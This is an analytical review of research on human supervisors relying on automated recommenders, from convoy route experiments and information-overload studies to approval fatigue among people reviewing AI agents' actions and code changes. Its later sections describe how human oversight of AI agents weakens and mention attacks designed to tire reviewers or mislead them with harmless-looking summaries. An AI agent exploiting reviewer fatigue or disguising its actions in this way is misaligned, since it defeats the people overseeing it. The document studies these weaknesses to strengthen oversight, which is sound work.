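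In one of the simplest versions, the thresholds for the right and wrong answers are both at distance a from the starting point, and evidence moves towards the right one at an average rate v. With the random variation set to a standard size, and leaving out the time for reading and pressing the button:

- share of right decisions = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))
- average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. If a and v are both 1, the supervisor is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving either the quality of the evidence or the supervisor's caution reduces accuracy to 73%, but halving the quality of the evidence lengthens the average decision to 0.92 units, while halving caution shortens it to 0.23 units.

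Decision time can help identify careless decisions, as Wright and colleagues hoped, but only when considered alongside accuracy and adjusted for reading time. Low caution is not quite the same as complacency, because someone in a hurry may reasonably settle for less evidence.

In 2021, the psychologists Luke Strickland, Shayne Loft and colleagues used models of how evidence builds up to a decision to study people working with a recommender. 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, either alone or with a recommender that was right 90% of the time. Right advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate and slower. In the model that explained this best, advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it contradicted, but could not trigger a decision by itself. In that model, participants followed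 wrong advice more often even though they still took in evidence about the aircraft and had not skipped the check.

A later study by the same group compared recommenders that were right 75% and 95% of the time. Participants mostly treated the less reliable one as an adviser, much as before. They treated the more reliable one's advice as evidence in itself, which could push them directly towards a decision, and this effect was stronger in people who trusted the recommender more. This is closer to what people usually mean by complacency, but advice that is right 95% of the time is strong evidence, so giving it a lot of weight may be justified.

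The convoy data are too sparse for this kind of analysis. Each participant made only eighteen decisions, and these involved reading and comparing several messages. Participants who saw no reasons took 3.5 seconds longer to decide about wrong proposals in the second experiment than in the first, but their discrimination hardly improved. In the simple model, greater caution alone would have made them both slower and more accurate. A cautious inference is that some of the extra time probably went into reading, or into making sense of evidence that pointed less clearly to an answer.

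Manzey and colleagues' approach is more practical when supervisors make only a few decisions. Researchers can record what information a supervisor opens before deciding, ask immediately after the decision what that information showed, and compare the results with those of people working without a recommender. In the convoy task, they would also need to tell participants how serious a needless detour is, because otherwise nobody can judge how much checking was justified.

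## Ambiguous information and deference to the recommender

In the first convoy experiment, participants who saw both the report age and the recommender's reasons accepted more than twice as many bad detours as those who saw only the reasons. Wright and colleagues think that the report age was ambiguous and that this led people to defer to the recommender.

Information is ambiguous when the supervisor cannot tell how it bears on the decision. For example, if a fog report is four hours old, the fog may well have cleared, which would favour staying on the planned road. But the report's age may mean only that nobody has confirmed the fog since, which is no reason to prefer either road. Participants learned what the number meant, but nobody told them how to use it.

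Ambiguous information is easy to confuse with other kinds that can also make a decision harder:

- Uncertain information leaves a fact in doubt, but its bearing is clear. A forecast might give a 60% chance that the fog is still there.
- Irrelevant information has no bearing on the decision. An example from the convoy experiments is an order for another unit to return to a rally point.
- Conflicting information points clearly in two directions, as when the map shows fog and the commander reports that it has gone.

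Whether information is ambiguous depends partly on who receives it. In the convoy task, participants could have worked out a use for the age of the reports. Each mission lasted about half an hour and even the newest reports were an hour old, so anything the commander sent during the mission was newer than the recommender's information, unless the commander was passing on old news. A participant who noticed this had an extra reason to believe the commander and reject the bad detours.

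Wright and colleagues do not use these terms consistently. They write that report age conveyed no uncertainty, but call it "uncertainty information" when they compare the two experiments. Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, describes reasoning "so transparent as to become ambiguous", which suggests that ambiguity comes from giving people too much information. But the amount of information does not determine whether it is ambiguous, since even a single number can be.

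### From ambiguity to deference

The argument is that participants had no clear use for report age, which made them less confident in their own reading of the map and the messages. People who are unsure tend to defer to a recommender, so they accepted more wrong recommendations.

The experiments measured only the rise in wrong acceptances. Wright and colleagues inferred from the instructions they had given that report age had no clear use. They list this as a limitation and suggest that participants may have used the number in different ways, depending on their experience. That is plausible, but nobody asked participants what they took the number to mean.

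There is no direct evidence that participants lost confidence. Wright and colleagues write that reasons made participants more confident about overruling the recommender, but they did not ask participants how sure they were of each decision. The closest measure is a question about how successful participants felt and how satisfied they were with their performance. In the first experiment, participants who saw report age rated themselves worse than those who saw only reasons (57.00 vs. 46.25, where lower is better). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the question covered the whole session, including the search for hostile targets.

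The researchers' prediction that ambiguous information would make people worse at forecasting the convoy's safety also failed. In the first experiment, participants who saw report age had the highest average score on the forecasting questions.

People presumably defer when they are unsure, and deferring can be the right choice. Suppose a recommender is right two-thirds of the time, as in the convoy task. Suppose also that wrongly accepting advice is as serious as wrongly rejecting it, and that the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the recommender's. If the supervisor's own reading is right with probability r and favours rejecting the advice, the odds that the advice is wrong are r to 2(1 − r). These odds favour rejection only if r is greater than two-thirds, so a supervisor who is less sure than that does better to accept.

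In the first experiment, participants who saw only reasons made the right decision 87% of the time. Someone that accurate would have to lose a lot of confidence before deferring seemed the better choice. But some participants were much less accurate than average, and a small loss of confidence might have been enough for them.

### Other explanations for the wrong acceptances

The rise could be due to chance, because each group had only twenty people and the number of wrong acceptances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.28 among participants who saw reasons and 2.32 among those who also saw report age. But if report age had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the first experiment would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also reports the rise, but it describes the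 first experiment, so it does not confirm the result independently.

The second experiment is a better check. Report age increased wrong acceptances there too, though not significantly. The average increase across the two experiments is about one extra wrong acceptance out of six, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.8. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

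The effect was also uneven. In the second experiment, eight of the twenty participants in each of these two groups accepted no bad detours. The others accepted an average of 1.5 with reasons alone and 2.5 with report age. This pattern is consistent with people interpreting the number differently and only some of those interpretations doing harm, but also with almost any other influence that affects some people more than others.

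Alternatively, the extra detail may have made the recommender look competent, much as an explanation can persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Trust should then rise, and participants should accept more detours, both good and bad. Participants who saw report age did accept slightly more good detours in both experiments, which is part of the shift in c. In the first experiment they also trusted the recommender more than participants who saw only reasons, scoring 61.60 against 54.40 on a scale from 12 to 84. But in the second experiment the trust scores were almost identical (52.00 and 51.75), although wrong acceptances still rose.

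Detail did not always increase trust, either. In the first experiment, participants who saw no reasons gave the recommender a trust score of 58.55, higher than the score from those who saw reasons. Perhaps reasons exposed the recommender's mistakes, while report age made its advice seem more precise without making mistakes easier to spot. The trust scores cannot settle this because participants gave them after the last mission, when those who had mostly agreed with the recommender may have rated it highly for that reason.

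Report age might also have drawn attention away from the commander's messages. Someone who misses the message that the fog has gone still sees a hazard icon and a recommendation to avoid the hazard, and will probably accept the recommendation. This would produce more wrong acceptances without more wrong rejections, which is what happened. It is unknown whether people looked at the messages less.

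The other tasks give mixed evidence about attention. In the first experiment, participants who saw report age found about as many hostile targets as those who saw only reasons (44.75 vs. 45.05) and answered more questions correctly about what they had passed on the road. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants watched their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. If so, they may well have shifted their attention from the messages to the camera feeds, rather than to the report age. In the second experiment, participants who saw report age found fewer targets (40.30 vs. 47.65). Their messages were longer, with a separate age for each hazard, so reading them may have left less time for the search.

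Workload ratings fell slightly in both experiments, although Wright and colleagues had predicted that the fullest display would overload people. Published descriptions of reported effort, one component of these ratings, are misleading. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) states that ambiguous information increased effort in the first experiment. In the Army report, average effort was 76.25 without reasons, 71.25 with reasons and 72.25 when report age was also shown, so adding report age raised it by only one point.

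Finally, some participants may have misused report age, letting an hour-old fog report outweigh an even newer message from the commander. If so, wrong acceptances would be most common when the report was recent. There is no reason to expect this pattern if people deferred because they could not interpret the age. Wright and colleagues published only the total number of wrong acceptances, so their results don't show whether people made more of them after one-hour-old reports than after six-hour-old ones.

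### How irrelevant information weakens a judgement

Research on irrelevant information gives some support to the idea that report age weakened people's own judgement. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported a "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details reduce the influence of useful evidence. People predicted poor grades for a student who studied three hours a week and good grades for one who studied 31 hours. When people also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved closer to the average.

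Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated this test with 160 students and told half of them they would have to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview. The table shows how far their predictions were from an average grade of 3.0.

| Information about the student | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
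| Study hours and contradictory evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Among people who expected an interview, irrelevant details weakened the predictions almost as much as evidence that pointed the other way. Caution alone does not explain this, because these people made more extreme predictions than the others when additional evidence supported the same conclusion. They also tried hard to find meaning in the irrelevant details. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable and would therefore do badly. Another thought that occasional sport showed high energy, which would help with academic work.

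Supervisors also answer for their decisions, so they may try equally hard to find meaning in an unexplained report age. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* gives another reason to expect this, attributing dilution partly to people's assumption in everyday conversation that whatever they are told is relevant. A number attached to every recommendation would seem relevant for the same reason.

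Useful but weak information can have a similar effect. According to *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, adding weak evidence to strong evidence for the same conclusion can make people less convinced, which suggests that they average the evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose the commander's message that the fog has gone counts as 8 points for the planned road, and the age of the fog report counts as 2 more. The total should be 10, but a supervisor who averages them arrives at 5. The report's age could therefore make the supervisor less willing to reject a bad detour, even if they correctly took it as a sign that the fog might have cleared.

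Dilution does not necessarily lead to deference, however. If the commander confirms that the fog is still there, an unexplained report age should weaken the case for the detour, so some people should reject good advice. It might also weaken the recommender's argument, since the age appears in the same message as the reason. Both effects would reduce reliance, but participants who saw report age made slightly fewer wrong rejections. Dilution can explain the results only if people defer to the recommendation when their own judgement is weakened.

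Irrelevant details do not always weaken a prediction. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart found that the result depends on how well the details fit the category a person already has in mind. A detail typical of a hard-working student can strengthen the prediction of good grades even if it is useless as evidence. Similarly, if people expect a competent scout's report to include a time, adding one might strengthen the recommender's case.

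*The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making* (Kohl, Sauer and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about confidence. Participants judged whether a flickering grid contained more blue or more orange pixels, and rated their confidence. As irrelevant white pixels increased from none to half of the grid, the share of high-confidence answers fell from about 60% to 30%. Participants also became worse at telling grids with more blue from grids with more orange, and were generally slower to answer.

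Kohl and colleagues were testing a theory in which people keep a separate tally of evidence that favours neither answer, and guess if that tally reaches its threshold first. A supervisor could accept the recommendation instead of guessing. This would connect lost confidence to deference, but the experiment had no recommender and so could not test the connection. The white pixels were also irrelevant rather than ambiguous, and because they were mixed in with the colours people had to judge, they were much harder to ignore than a report age at the end of a message.

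### When extra information makes people more confident

Other studies have found that extra information makes people more confident without making them more accurate. *Additional information* summarises a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which psychologists received more and more material about a clinical case. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising.

More information can raise people's confidence while lowering their accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names. Those who knew the names were more confident but less accurate. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008), Tsai, Klayman and Hastie suggest that people fail to allow for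 their limited ability to use additional information.

These results are a problem for the ambiguity argument. If report age made supervisors more confident in their own reading, they should overrule the recommender more often, whether its advice was good or bad. The results fit the convoy data only if report age made supervisors more confident in the recommender instead. Trust scores rose in the first experiment, which is consistent with that, but not in the second.

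The difference between these studies and those on dilution may come from whether people think they can use the information. Unlike white pixels in a grid, a team's name brings to mind players, past games and a reputation, so it feels useful. Report age could make supervisors more confident if they think they know how long fog lasts, or less confident if they have no idea. Testing the argument that report age led to deference by reducing confidence therefore requires measuring confidence, which the convoy experiments did not do.

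### Testing report age with and without a rule

An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching some participants how to use report age. In the convoy task, a suitable rule would be to follow the commander's message whenever it is newer than the recommender's information. The experiment needs four groups, all of which see the recommender's reasons. Two groups also see report age and two do not, and one group in each pair learns the rule. The pair that doesn't see report age is needed because the rule might help anyone by reminding them to check the commander's messages.

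If ambiguity is the problem, report age should increase wrong acceptances only among people who have not learned the rule. To test whether any extra item has the same effect, a fifth group could see a reference number they know is meaningless. The table shows how each explanation predicts wrong acceptances will change, compared with people who had the same training but saw only reasons.

| Explanation | Report age without the rule | Report age with the rule | Meaningless number |
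|---|---|---|---|
| People defer because the age is ambiguous | Increase | No increase | No increase |
| Detail makes the recommender look competent | Increase | Increase | Possibly an increase |
| The extra item distracts from the commander's messages | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| People give recent reports too much weight | Increase, mainly for recent reports | No increase | No increase |

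As Manzey and colleagues did, the experimenters would need to record what participants checked, including the commander's messages, and question them right after some decisions. They could ask participants what the report age implied and how sure they were that the hazard was still there. Confidence should fall if the ambiguity argument is right. Varying the report age independently of whether the hazard had cleared would show whether people were relying too much on recent reports.

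The earlier experiment compared colour-coded information with no such information, rather than with ages given without interpretation, so it does not show whether ambiguity causes deference.

The new experiment would have to be much larger than the original ones. Suppose report age causes one extra wrong acceptance out of six and the rule removes the effect completely. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, each of the four main groups would need about 55 people if scores varied as much as in the second convoy experiment, and about 110 if they varied as much as in the first.

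## Information load and the cost of checking

Extra information can make wrong advice harder to catch even when the information is clear. A supervisor may be overloaded, meaning that the display shows more items than they can combine into a judgement. Or they may be able to combine the items but feel that checking isn't worth the effort. Paying people more for accuracy should help if effort is the obstacle, but it can do little for someone who is overloaded.

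Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, define information overload as the point at which a task demands more processing than a person's cognitive capacity allows. Researchers often draw the effect as an upside-down U, in which decisions improve as information is added, then get worse beyond some threshold. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, include in the load not only the number of items but also the steps needed to reach a decision and any changes in the information along the way.

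The two convoy experiments differed a lot by these standards. In the first, the recommender's fullest message typically contained one hazard and the age of the report. In the second, it contained three hazards, each with a weight and an age, for a total of nine items to compare with the map and the commander's messages.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose a supervisor accepts advice unless a check shows that it is wrong. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, q the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and k the cost of checking. A check prevents the loss only when the advice is wrong and the check reveals it, so checking pays when:

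p × q × L > k

In the convoy task, a third of the proposals were wrong, so p is 1/3. If q is 0.6 and L is 50, a check saves 10 on average, so it is worth making at a cost of 8 but not at a cost of 12. If q rises to 0.9, the average saving becomes 15, and a check is worth making even at a cost of 12.

Added information can change both q and k. Suppose an extra item raises k, the cost of a check, from 8 to 12 because there is more to read. If the supervisor has to read everything, checking is then worthwhile only if the item also raises q above 0.72. A more informative display can therefore give supervisors good reason to check less. This problem disappears if they can easily skip the extra item.

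The rule also shows why people check reliable systems less. With the original figures (q of 0.6, L of 50 and k of 8), checking is worthwhile only if more than about 27% of recommendations are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, a check saves 1.5 on average, so k would have to be below 1.5 for checking to be worthwhile.

Checking can also make a supervisor neglect other tasks. In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people in a flight simulation to do a tracking task and manage fuel while watching for engine faults that an automated system had missed. People missed many more of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected the faults well when monitoring was their only task.

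The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- A check can make good advice look bad. Suppose this happens for one right recommendation in ten, and a wrong rejection also costs 50. The average saving falls from 10 to about 6.7, so a check that costs 8 no longer pays.
- A check also teaches the supervisor how reliable the recommender is, which helps with later decisions. Someone who never checks may not notice when p rises.
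- The supervisor pays the cost of checking, but other people may bear the loss. A check can be worthwhile for an organisation and still be a poor bargain for an employee with a daily quota.
- People have to estimate p, q and L, and may get them badly wrong. This may be why a single early failure made people in Manzey and colleagues' experiment check more.

### More route information and fewer failed missions

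*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier pair of experiments at the Army laboratory that varied the amount of information directly. In each experiment, 60 people guided a simulated team of soldiers through a city. At each of ten pauses in the simulation, they chose one of three routes. The soldiers had to arrive with enough energy left and, in the second experiment, enough battery and fuel for a robot.

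All participants saw a map with the routes coloured green, yellow or red to show how demanding they were. Two thirds also saw the exact demands of each route in text boxes and a bar graph. Half of them also saw a graph that projected resource use over the rest of the mission.

| Experiment and display | Total decision time (seconds) | Failed missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1: coloured map | 85.3 | 0 of 20 |
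| 1: map and exact demands | 103.3 | 0 of 20 |
| 1: map, exact demands and projection | 103.3 | 0 of 20 |
| 2: coloured map | 91.6 | 12 of 20 |
| 2: map and exact demands | 158.4 | 5 of 20 |
| 2: map, exact demands and projection | 183.4 | 3 of 20 |

In the second experiment, people with more information took longer but failed less often. The figures of 5 and 3 are inferred from the number of participants who ran short of battery or fuel with each display. The difference between those two displays could easily be due to chance, but the high failure rate with the coloured map is unlikely to be. People who had only the map likely failed more often because they couldn't see the robot's battery and fuel demands, which appeared only in the text boxes and graphs.

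The signs of overload are weaker. In the first experiment, about half of the people who had the bar graph relied on it most. In the second, participants with the fullest display split about equally among four sources, including the gauges, which showed what was left but not what each route would use. The researchers think they struggled to work out which information mattered.

They also found that people who failed had often relied on unsuitable sources. But 12 of the 20 people who failed had seen only the coloured map, so they had nothing better to rely on. Among people with the fullest display, those who failed took longer than those who succeeded, but only three in that group failed.

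Participants also seem to have learned to handle the load. In the second experiment, people with the projection were slowest over the first two decisions and then took about as long as those without it. The researchers suggest that these participants had started to ignore the projection. By the tenth decision, people with the fuller displays were almost as fast as those with only the map.

These experiments test information load more directly than reliance. The system listed the demands of three routes but recommended none, so there was no wrong advice to accept. The researchers also did not measure workload, which they list as a limitation.

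### Overlooking an error in a detailed display

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test of whether detail hides a recommender's errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people used a statistical model to help them estimate the sale prices of New York apartments. Some people saw how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but all participants saw all eight facts and the same predictions.

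Most of the apartments were ordinary, but a few had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced these much too high. People who could see the calculation corrected these errors less than people who could not. Seeing the calculation also didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them.

Seeing the calculation might have made people trust the model more, or it might have distracted them from the odd number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports distraction, because the difference between people who saw the calculation and people who didn't almost disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the calculation corrected the model's errors better than those who saw it in the first two experiments.

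The note does not completely separate overload from the cost of checking. It left all the detail on the screen but told people where to look, so it also made checking easier. In the rule, a crowded display can lower q, because people miss the relevant fact, and raise k, because they have to search for it.

More detail lowers performance in some cases but not others. Salimzadeh and colleagues cite one experiment in which people working with an AI system did worse when they could see more features, and another in which a more complex task did not affect performance because participants learned as they went.

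### Workload in the convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues did not find that participants in the second convoy experiment reported a higher workload than those in the first, although they had predicted this. A higher reported workload would be expected if the second experiment had overloaded people. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which combines mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their view of their own performance into a score out of 100.

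| Display | Workload, experiment 1 | Workload, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| Reasons | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Reasons and report age | 60.7 | 61.5 |

None of the differences between the experiments is statistically significant. Averaged over the three displays, workload was 0.2 points higher in the second experiment, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4.4 to 4.8. A large overall increase is therefore unlikely, although a small one is possible. Pupil size and the number and length of fixations did not differ significantly either.

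These results count against the simplest version of the overload account, in which extra information makes the work feel harder and people defer to the recommender, but they do not rule out overload. The simulation paused while participants chose a route, so they could take longer when they had more information, and they did. They may also have stopped trying to use some of the information, which would have kept their workload down. Workload ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot lowered their workload ratings, but neither tool made them consistently more accurate.

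Wright and colleagues suggest opposite workload explanations for complacency in their two experiments. In the first, people who saw report age felt less time pressure than those who saw only reasons (45.75 vs. 61.75), and the researchers suggest that they may have become disengaged. In the second, they suggest that report age may have overworked people, who then became complacent. Yet the group that saw report age had the lowest average mental demand in that experiment (72.25, compared with 76.50 for reasons alone and 83.75 for no reasons). If both low and high workload can explain complacency, the workload ratings cannot test the explanation.

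In the second experiment, people who saw report age found fewer hostile targets, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This is the better evidence for overload, although they did not rate the work as harder.

### Memory, spatial ability and complacency potential

If extra information strains people's capacity, those with more capacity should cope better. Wright and colleagues tested participants' working memory (holding information in mind while using it), spatial visualisation (turning objects around in the mind) and spatial orientation (keeping track of directions). They used questionnaires to measure participants' potential for complacency and how well they thought they controlled their attention. The table shows how these measures related to route decisions.

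| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | No significant relation | High scorers made fewer wrong acceptances in one analysis, but not in another |
| Spatial visualisation | High scorers decided better | No significant relation |
| Spatial orientation | No significant relation | People with better orientation decided better |
| Control of attention | No significant relation | High scorers decided better (borderline) |
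| Complacency potential | No significant relation | High scorers rejected fewer bad detours |

More of these measures mattered in the second experiment, as expected from the capacity argument. In that experiment, people with better working memory and spatial orientation also understood the situation better. Wright and colleagues conclude that individual differences may matter more than access to the recommender's reasons when people have a lot of information about the task.

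The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers tested many relations, so some would probably have reached significance by chance. One kind of spatial ability mattered in the first experiment and another kind in the second, which a general shortage of capacity does not explain. The working memory result disappeared when the researchers divided participants into high and low scorers, although that is a weaker test because it ignores differences within each half.

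Reasons may also help some people more than others. In the first experiment, people with good spatial visualisation made better decisions than the rest when they saw reasons, but not with the other two displays. In the second, people with a low potential for complacency rejected more bad detours than those with a high potential, but only in the groups that saw reasons. The effect of the trait did not differ significantly between displays in either experiment, so another experiment is needed to confirm these patterns.

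### Making checks cheaper

The clearest evidence that people weigh the effort of checking comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes made mistakes. The researchers argue that people choose between relying on the system and putting effort into the task, either by solving the maze themselves or by checking the system's answer.

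In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further. Overreliance also fell when the researchers offered more money for correct answers. In another study, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the mazes were hard.

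The rule predicts the effect of money, because a larger reward raises L. If people had accepted wrong answers only because they could not judge them, a larger reward should have made little difference, so at least some of the overreliance was a choice about effort.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. For example, a person who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from an explanation that takes just as long to read and check. In 2023 the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued that explanations must make an AI system's answer easier to verify if they are to help people make better decisions than either the people or the system would make alone. They concluded that most explanations do not make verification easier.

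Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though. Anyone who traces a path can see whether it reaches the exit, so q is close to 1. In the convoy task, a supervisor who reads the recommender's reason still has to find the right message from the commander and decide whether it is newer. Making an explanation easier to read will not help much if the evidence needed to test it is elsewhere or does not exist.

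### Reviewing AI output in volume

People who work with AI agents may have to approve hundreds of actions or review dozens of code changes. Each check may be quick, but together they can take more time than anyone has. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

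Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had gone through automatically, for example because the user had turned on a setting that allows everything without asking. Users who don't allow actions automatically can face hundreds of requests in a session.

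In 31 cases, the request did not tell the user what they needed to know. For instance, a request may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files. Reading such a request carefully hardly raises the chance of catching a mistake, so q stays low. These reports omit the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

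*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months in 2025 as they reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. Each person reviewed at least ten changes, and together they made 11,429 reviews. A reviewer could approve a change, ask for revisions or just comment. The table compares the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
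|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Revisions requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28% between the first and second half of their reviews. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust alone. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before.

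That argument conflicts with the checking rule. If the agents' code improves, p falls, and it makes sense to inspect less. Better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so the number of comments is an uncertain measure of effort. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

They did try to rule out improvement in the AI's code in other ways. In their analysis, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, and the proposed changes did not get smaller. But each reviewer gains experience over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, and small changes are not necessarily good ones. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. This is consistent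 with both better AI code and misplaced trust in it.

Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. That time includes waiting, so the increase does not show that they spent longer reading the code. A backlog would lengthen the wait and leave less time for each review.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight, and that Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

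When time is short, it makes sense to send people fewer decisions so they can spend it on the checks that save the most per minute. Suppose deleting a database is wrong 1% of the time, each error costs 10,000, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of errors. That check saves 8 per minute on average. If renaming a file is wrong 10% of the time, each error costs 10, and a one-minute check catches 90% of errors, that check saves only 0.9 per minute. The reviewer should check the deletion first, although it is much more likely to be right. This approach works only if something reliably identifies the dangerous actions, because reviewers can't catch errors in requests they never see.

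To keep reviewers effective, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving them between tasks and removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. Rewarding good oversight instead would bring the reviewer's L closer to the loss that others would suffer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a limit on how much each person reviews in a given period. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Yu and colleagues lacked such a measure. A falling catch rate on errors of similar difficulty would show that review was getting worse, regardless of any change in the quality of the agents' work.

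Planted errors might also encourage people to check. If 1% of requests are wrong and planted errors make up another 5%, a reviewer faces an error rate of about 6%. If the reviewer is held equally accountable for every missed error, the planted errors make checking worth about six times as much effort. The organisation would also have to count how many good requests reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

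## Situation awareness and the ability to catch wrong advice

A common argument for giving supervisors more information is that it improves their situation awareness, or understanding of what is going on, which makes them more likely to notice wrong advice. In the convoy task, a supervisor who sees the commander's message, understands that the fog has gone and expects the planned road to be safe should reject the detour.

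The argument fails if the information does not improve awareness, if it improves awareness only of facts irrelevant to the advice, or if the supervisor knows the relevant fact and accepts the advice anyway.

### How the convoy experiments measured awareness

Wright and colleagues questioned participants during the missions, through the window that also showed the commander's messages. Each participant answered 54 multiple-choice questions over three missions, 18 for each level of awareness:

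- Perception questions asked about vehicles and people along the road, such as who was standing next to a dump truck the convoy had just passed.
- Projection questions came right after each route decision. They asked how safe the current route would be, with four answers from "completely safe" to "completely unsafe".
- Comprehension questions came shortly afterwards and asked why the convoy was on its current route. Participants could select one or more of four hazards to avoid, or answer that the route was clear.

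Higher scores are better, and some scores are negative, so wrong answers must have lost points. Individual projection scores ran from −18 to 18, which suggests that each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one. On that scale, someone who answered every question and scored 8 got 13 of the 18 right.

The table shows the average scores beside two measures of the route decisions: the number of bad detours participants rejected, and d′, which reflects how well they told bad detours from good ones.

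| Experiment and display | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Bad detours rejected (of 6) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no reasons | 1.35 | 10.90 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 1.36 |
| 1: reasons | 0.10 | 12.55 | 3.35 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| 1: reasons and report age | 3.85 | 11.25 | 8.10 | 3.35 | 1.68 |
| 2: no reasons | 1.60 | 14.80 | 2.90 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| 2: reasons | 2.25 | 13.20 | 0.45 | 5.10 | 1.51 |
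| 2: reasons and report age | 1.55 | 15.20 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 1.32 |

### Did more information improve awareness?

Comprehension was better in the second experiment, where the map also showed hazards on the detour. It rose from 10.90 to 14.80 among participants who saw no reasons, and from 11.25 to 15.20 among those who saw reasons and report age. Both increases are too large to attribute to chance.

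Among participants who saw only reasons, comprehension rose from 12.55 to 13.20, which could easily be due to chance. Wright and colleagues conclude that the amount of task information had no effect on awareness in this group. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3.0 to 4.3, which includes gains as large as those in the other two groups. Scores in this group also varied widely in the second experiment, from 0 to 24.

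The scoring may account for some of the improvement. In the first experiment, the best comprehension score in each group was 18, or one point per question. In the second, the best scores were 20, 24 and 25. The map in the second experiment showed three hazards instead of one, so there were probably more right answers to select, and a participant could score higher without understanding the situation any better.

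The extra task information did not reliably change perception with any of the displays. It did not reliably improve projection either. Among participants who saw report age, projection fell from 8.10 to 2.00 even though comprehension rose. Forecasting may have been harder in the second experiment because the detour could have hazards of its own, but the same change in the task did not lower projection among participants who saw no reasons.

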